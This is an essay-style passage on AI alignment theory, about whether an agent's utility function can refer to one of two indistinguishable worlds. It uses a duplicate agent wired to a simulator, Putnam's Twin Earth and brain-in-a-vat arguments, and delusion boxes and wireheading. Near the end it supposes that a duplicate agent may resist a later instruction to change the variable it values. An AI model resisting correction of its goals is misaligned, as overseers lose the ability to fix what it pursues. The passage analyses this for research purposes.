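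These tests also answer part of the sceptical reading. When the guard scratches the stone, finds that it is glass and goes after the thief, it treats its earlier value as a mistake. This is not just an observer's interpretation, because the correction changes what the guard does. A guard whose utility function is about the picture would make the same discovery and stay where it was. The difference between a false belief and a wrong goal is therefore partly a difference in behaviour, and a designer can test for it by revealing a fake and watching what the agent does.

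Such a test works only if the guard can do something that would expose the fake. If a copy would pass every test the guard could ever make, the guard would behave the same way with the copy as with the diamond. Only the guard's history or surroundings could then make its variable stand for one and not the other.

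## Can a utility refer to one of two worlds the agent cannot tell apart?

A glass copy that passes every test the guard could ever make is an extreme case of a general problem. Two environments ν and μ are *indistinguishable* if, whatever policy π the agent follows, every history h has the same probability in both:

P(h | ν, π) = P(h | μ, π)

Castro, Panangaden and Precup, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, use a similar test for the hidden states of a single environment. They call two states trace equivalent if both give the same probabilities of observations for every sequence of actions.

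The definition has to cover every policy, because an agent can miss a difference by never looking for it. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) gives the example of a maze where an agent can wait or run. Each time the agent waits, it sees a random cue, "left" or "right". In one model of the maze, running to the end of the corridor shows the agent its first cue again, and in another it shows a random cue. An agent that always waits will never find out which model is true. But an agent that saw "left" first, ran, and then saw "right" could rule out the model that repeats the cue.

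If no policy separates the two environments, learning can't either. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them after a history h are

w(ν | h) / w(μ | h) = w(ν) · P(h | ν, π) / [w(μ) · P(h | μ, π)] = w(ν) / w(μ)

where w is the agent's credence. The two probabilities of h are equal and cancel, so the odds never change. Cohen's agent could at least test one of its models of reward with a piece of paper. Here no such test exists.

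*Task-Aware Identifiability* (Jiao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same limit as an error rate. If two hidden states are equally likely, an observer guessing which one is present will be wrong at least ½(1 − d) of the time, where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any set of observations. With d = 0.6, the minimum error is 20%. With d = 0, it is 50%, and repeating the same measurement doesn't reduce it.

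Any utility function on observations or histories has the same expected value in two indistinguishable environments, because the agent's histories have the same probabilities in both. A utility function on states can have different expected values in the two environments, for example if it assigns 1 to a real diamond and 0 to a perfect copy.

### An agent and its duplicate

Suppose the variables s, r and v in Hibbard's first example are switches in a machine, and wires connect the machine to the agent's two sensors. A second building contains an identical agent and, behind a locked door, an identical machine. The second agent's sensors are wired instead to a computer that simulates the machine. The simulated variables ŝ, r̂ and v̂ follow the same rules as the switches, including the 1% chance of a flip. By coincidence, the simulation's flips happen on the same steps as the first machine's,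 so the two agents get the same readings. The machine behind the door flips on different steps.

Both agents look for the shortest program that explains their readings and arrive at the model with s′, r′ and v′. A variable for the locked door or the simulator would make the program longer without improving its predictions. They then match the specification, "the variable that neither sensor shows", to r′. Both make the same guesses and leave their delusion boxes off.

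A better learning algorithm wouldn't help the agent tell the two worlds apart. Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* that, under certain conditions, a model that predicts the data nearly as well as the true one must also have nearly the right hidden dynamics. They need those conditions because different hidden dynamics can otherwise produce the same observations. Even then, the guarantee holds only up to a relabelling of the hidden states. Relabelling s, r and v as ŝ, r̂ and v̂ turns the part of the first agent's environment that affects its sensors into the corresponding part of the duplicate's.

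The duplicate's guess always equals r̂. In the long run the guess equals the switch r behind the door only half the time, since the two sets of variables run independently and each variable is true half the time. So the duplicate's average utility is 1 if its utility function is about r̂ and 0.5 if it is about r. The duplicate calculates 1 in either case, because the formula contains only r′.

### Could a designer simply write the difference in?

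A designer could make a utility function refer to one of two indistinguishable worlds if the agent keeps many hypotheses, as AIXI does, and its utility function is defined on the program that runs the world. Suppose such an agent assigns probability 0.8 to being in the first building and 0.2 to being in the second. One utility function gives 1 for matching the machine's switch, and another gives 1 for matching whatever variable plays the switch's role behind the sensors. An agent that guesses r′ expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 under the first function and 1 under the second. No other guess does better under either function, so agents with these two functions behave alike.

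The example can be extended with a lever that reduces the agent's utility by 0.02 when pulled. In the second building, pulling it makes the locked machine copy the simulator for one step. In the first, it does nothing. The sensors never show any effect. An agent that values the machine's switch expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 if it pulls the lever, so it pulls. An agent that values whatever lies behind its sensors doesn't. A utility function can therefore refer to one of two indistinguishable worlds, and this can change what the agent does. However, pulling is worthwhile only if the agent's credence in the second building is above 0.04, and no evidence can correct that credence.

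Kosoy regards a preference between two worlds the agent cannot tell apart as a defect. Kosoy compares it to Alice, the charity donor, caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition had no observable effects, instead of about people in Africa. Kosoy's instrumental rewards rule out such preferences by definition. This excludes some preferences that people seem to have, such as wanting a friend to be conscious rather than a perfect imitation, if no test could distinguish them.

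Hibbard's agent can't have such a preference until its model includes both the machine and the simulator. Before then it has only r′, and the dispute is about what r′ refers to in each building.

### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid its people call "water" is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes the same as H₂O, fills the lakes and quenches thirst. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, an Earthling named Oscar₁ and his counterpart Oscar₂ could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings. Putnam argues that "water" still referred to H₂O when Oscar₁ used it and to XYZ when Oscar₂ did, so a speaker's thoughts and feelings alone don't determine what a word refers to.

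His explanation starts from how people introduce such words. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means the liquid in the glass and anything that is the same liquid. What counts as the same liquid depends on the liquid's nature, which people may take a long time to discover. If the glass turns out to hold gin, the speaker didn't intend the definition to stand, and a fallback condition applies instead.

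In the duplicate case, r′ corresponds to the word "water", the switch r to H₂O and the simulated r̂ to XYZ. On this analogy, the duplicate has not been fooled. Oscar₂ has true beliefs about XYZ, not false beliefs about H₂O, and the duplicate likewise guesses r̂ correctly every time.

The analogy is imperfect because chemists can tell the liquids apart. Putnam supposes that scientists in 1750 would have needed about fifty years to do so. Earth and Twin Earth are therefore indistinguishable only to people who can't yet run the right tests.

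Some goals can't be used to construct a Twin Earth case. Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, calls an expression "Twin-Earthable" if a twin's use of it could apply to something else, and notes that "water" is Twin-Earthable but "zero" isn't. If the two agents had to output the binary digits of π instead of guessing a switch, their utility functions would refer to the same digits in both buildings.

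### Brains in a vat

In *Reason, Truth, and History* (1981), Putnam applied a similar idea to a brain that has spent its whole existence in a vat, where a computer gives it all the experiences of an ordinary life. The brain and the computer came about by accident, so no one outside has passed anything on to them. Putnam argues that the brain can't truly say "I am a brain in a vat":

1. The brain has never had any contact with real vats, directly or through other people, so its word "vat" doesn't refer to them.
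2. If the word refers to anything, it refers to the vats in its simulated world, or to whatever in the computer produces them.
3. The brain isn't in one of those, so its sentence is false.

By the same reasoning, the duplicate's r′ can't stand for the switch behind the door, because that switch has never affected the duplicate. But engineers wrote the duplicate's simulator to imitate the machine, and the specification came from a designer who may have had the machine in mind. Someone who thinks r′ is about the original switch can therefore appeal to an indirect link from the machine to r′, a kind of link that Putnam's brain lacks.

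The argument also depends on the brain having always been in the vat. Someone whose brain went into a vat last night learned the word "vat" from real vats, so this morning he can correctly think that he is in one. Nozick's experience machine is about such a person, who already wants to write a real novel before plugging in.

The same goes for delusion boxes. If the first agent turns on its own box, its model represents the box, and r′ remains an increasingly uncertain estimate of the switch. If an intruder instead secretly moves the agent's wires to a simulator that starts from the machine's present state, the agent notices nothing. Its guesses continue to match the switch until the machine or the simulator flips, which takes about 50 steps on average, and after that they are often wrong. It is natural to say that this agent has false beliefs about the switch, since r′ tracked the switch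 while the agent was learning. After years on the new wires this is less clear, because r′ may have come to refer to the simulator, much as Dennett's drinks machine gradually became a detector of Panamanian coins.

The duplicate had no earlier contact with the switch, so the case for saying it is wrong about the switch is much weaker. It is also not wireheading in either sense of getting what it wants by interfering with a measurement, because somebody else chose its inputs and it has not tampered with them.

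### One goal or two?

Philosophers call mental content *narrow* if it doesn't depend on the individual's surroundings and *wide* if it does. Brown (2011) says in *Narrow Mental Content* that the existence of narrow content is controversial. Putnam illustrates the contrast with jealousy. In the ordinary sense, a person can be jealous of someone only if the other person exists. A narrow version of jealousy would have to allow a person to be jealous of a hallucination.

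On a narrow reading of the utility function, the agent and its duplicate have the same goal, which their shared model determines. The goal is for the agent's guess to match whatever plays the role of r′ in its surroundings. This reading gives a simple explanation of why the two act alike, and it lets a designer find the goal by reading the code. It doesn't make them wireheads, because whatever plays that role is outside the agent in both buildings.

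But a narrow goal isn't enough by itself to determine how well the duplicate is doing, because scoring a guess requires looking at a particular variable. *The Pointers Problem* runs into the same difficulty with human values. It describes asking whether values defined in a person's model are satisfied outside that model as a "type error", yet it also maintains that a person wants others to be happy in fact and not just in that person's own estimate.

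A wide reading gives the two agents different goals, one about a switch and the other about a variable in a computer, each with a definite standard of success. On this reading, we could also say what each agent had lost contact with if someone exchanged their wires. However, the difference in goals hasn't affected anything the agents have done, and inspecting their code wouldn't reveal it. Their surroundings don't determine what each goal is about without a theory of reference either. A causal theory favours r̂ as the duplicate's target, while a theory based on the designer's intentions may favour the switch behind the door.

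One could instead hold that what the duplicate would do if it learned more fully determines which variable it values. We can't infer this from its behavior so far, because the duplicate can't affect r or r̂, and *The Pointers Problem* points out that an agent's choices give no evidence about how it values things they don't influence. On this dispositional reading, two agents have different goals if, on discovering the machine, one would switch to it and the other would stay with the simulator.

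Putnam's example raises an objection to the dispositional reading. If someone had handed Oscar₁ a glass of XYZ in 1750, he would have called it water. Putnam considers this a mistake, not evidence that the word covered XYZ. A defender can reply that only Oscar₁'s response *after* learning the chemistry counts. But then the defender has to say how much the agent must learn, and in what order, since a different order might lead it to a different answer. And if a bug made the duplicate choose the wrong variable after all this learning, the defender would have no grounds for calling the choice wrong.

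### The duplicate discovers the simulator

Suppose the duplicate has a command it has never used. While the command is on, the duplicate's sensors show the machine behind the door instead of the simulator. In the first building, the same command does nothing. The two environments can therefore be told apart, and they look the same only under policies that leave the command off, as the maze does to an agent that always waits.

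The duplicate tries the command and learns a new model with six variables, which also records that three of them imitate the other three. Its sensors show ŝ and v̂ when the command is off and s and v when it is on, but they never show r̂ or r. The specification now fits two variables equally well, and Hibbard warns that matching can fail in such cases. What the duplicate does next depends on how its designer told it to revise its utility function.

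| Instruction | Variable it selects | What the duplicate does |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the old specification again | r̂ and r tie | It may fail, or keep looking for a better match |
| Keep the variable that lay behind its past readings | r̂ | Leaves the command off |
| Choose the translation that best preserves the old model's predictions | r̂ | Leaves the command off |
| Value what the designer meant | r, if the designer meant the machine | Keeps the command on |
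| Exclude imitations | r | Keeps the command on |
| Score each guess by the second sensor one step later, with the command off | r̂ | Leaves the command off |
| Score each guess by the second sensor one step later, with the command on | r | Keeps the command on |

If the duplicate values r, it keeps the command on because it has to see s to guess r at the next step.

Under the instruction about past readings, r′ works like "water" in Putnam's account. For the duplicate, it picks out r̂, just as Oscar₂'s word "water" picks out XYZ. De Blanc's method of translating between models would probably give the same result. A translation through the machine's variables would get about half of the old sensor readings wrong.

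Deferring to the designer resembles another of Putnam's examples. He can't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still applies only to elms, as it does when anyone else uses it. Similarly, a duplicate instructed to defer can start without the right variable in mind, but it needs to find out what the designer meant. A designer who chose the simulator on purpose might have meant r̂.

The last two instructions are tests of the kind that Kosoy's rewards require. They work because v copies r one step later, so the second sensor shows whether the guess was right. In the first building, the test gives the same result whether the command is on or off. A designer who knew only that building might not think to specify the command's setting, and would discover too late that the setting determines what the duplicate values.

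A designer could also make the duplicate split its utility evenly when two variables fit. It would then get 0.5 for matching r̂ and 0.5 for matching r. It would average 0.75 whichever set of variables it watched, so the command would no longer matter to it.

### Does the choice of reading change any prediction?

Given the duplicate's program and its surroundings, all three readings predict the same behaviour. For example, the instruction to keep the variable responsible for past readings leads the first agent to r and the duplicate to r̂, although their programs are identical. On the narrow reading, the goal is the rule they share; on the wide reading, it is the variable that the rule picks out in each building; and on the dispositional reading, it is the fact that each agent would follow the rule.

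On a wide reading, the duplicate's utility function has been about r̂ all along, but what r′ referred to before the discovery does not predict whether the duplicate will resist an instruction to value r. That depends on when the instruction entered the program and how the agent plans. If the duplicate has already settled on r̂ and the instruction arrives as a later modification, it may well resist, because guesses that match r would match r̂ only half the time. If the instruction was part of its utility function from the beginning, the duplicate maximizes its present function by following it.

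The readings differ on what counts as a mistake. On a causal version of the wide reading, a duplicate that switches to the machine has changed its goal, but if the designer's intention fixes the goal, the duplicate has discovered what its goal already was. A designer need not settle this dispute but must decide which variable the duplicate should pursue and write the instruction accordingly. If the duplicate had neither the command nor any other way to discover the simulator, the instruction would never apply, and the readings would differ only on whether the duplicate's guesses should score 1 or 0.5.
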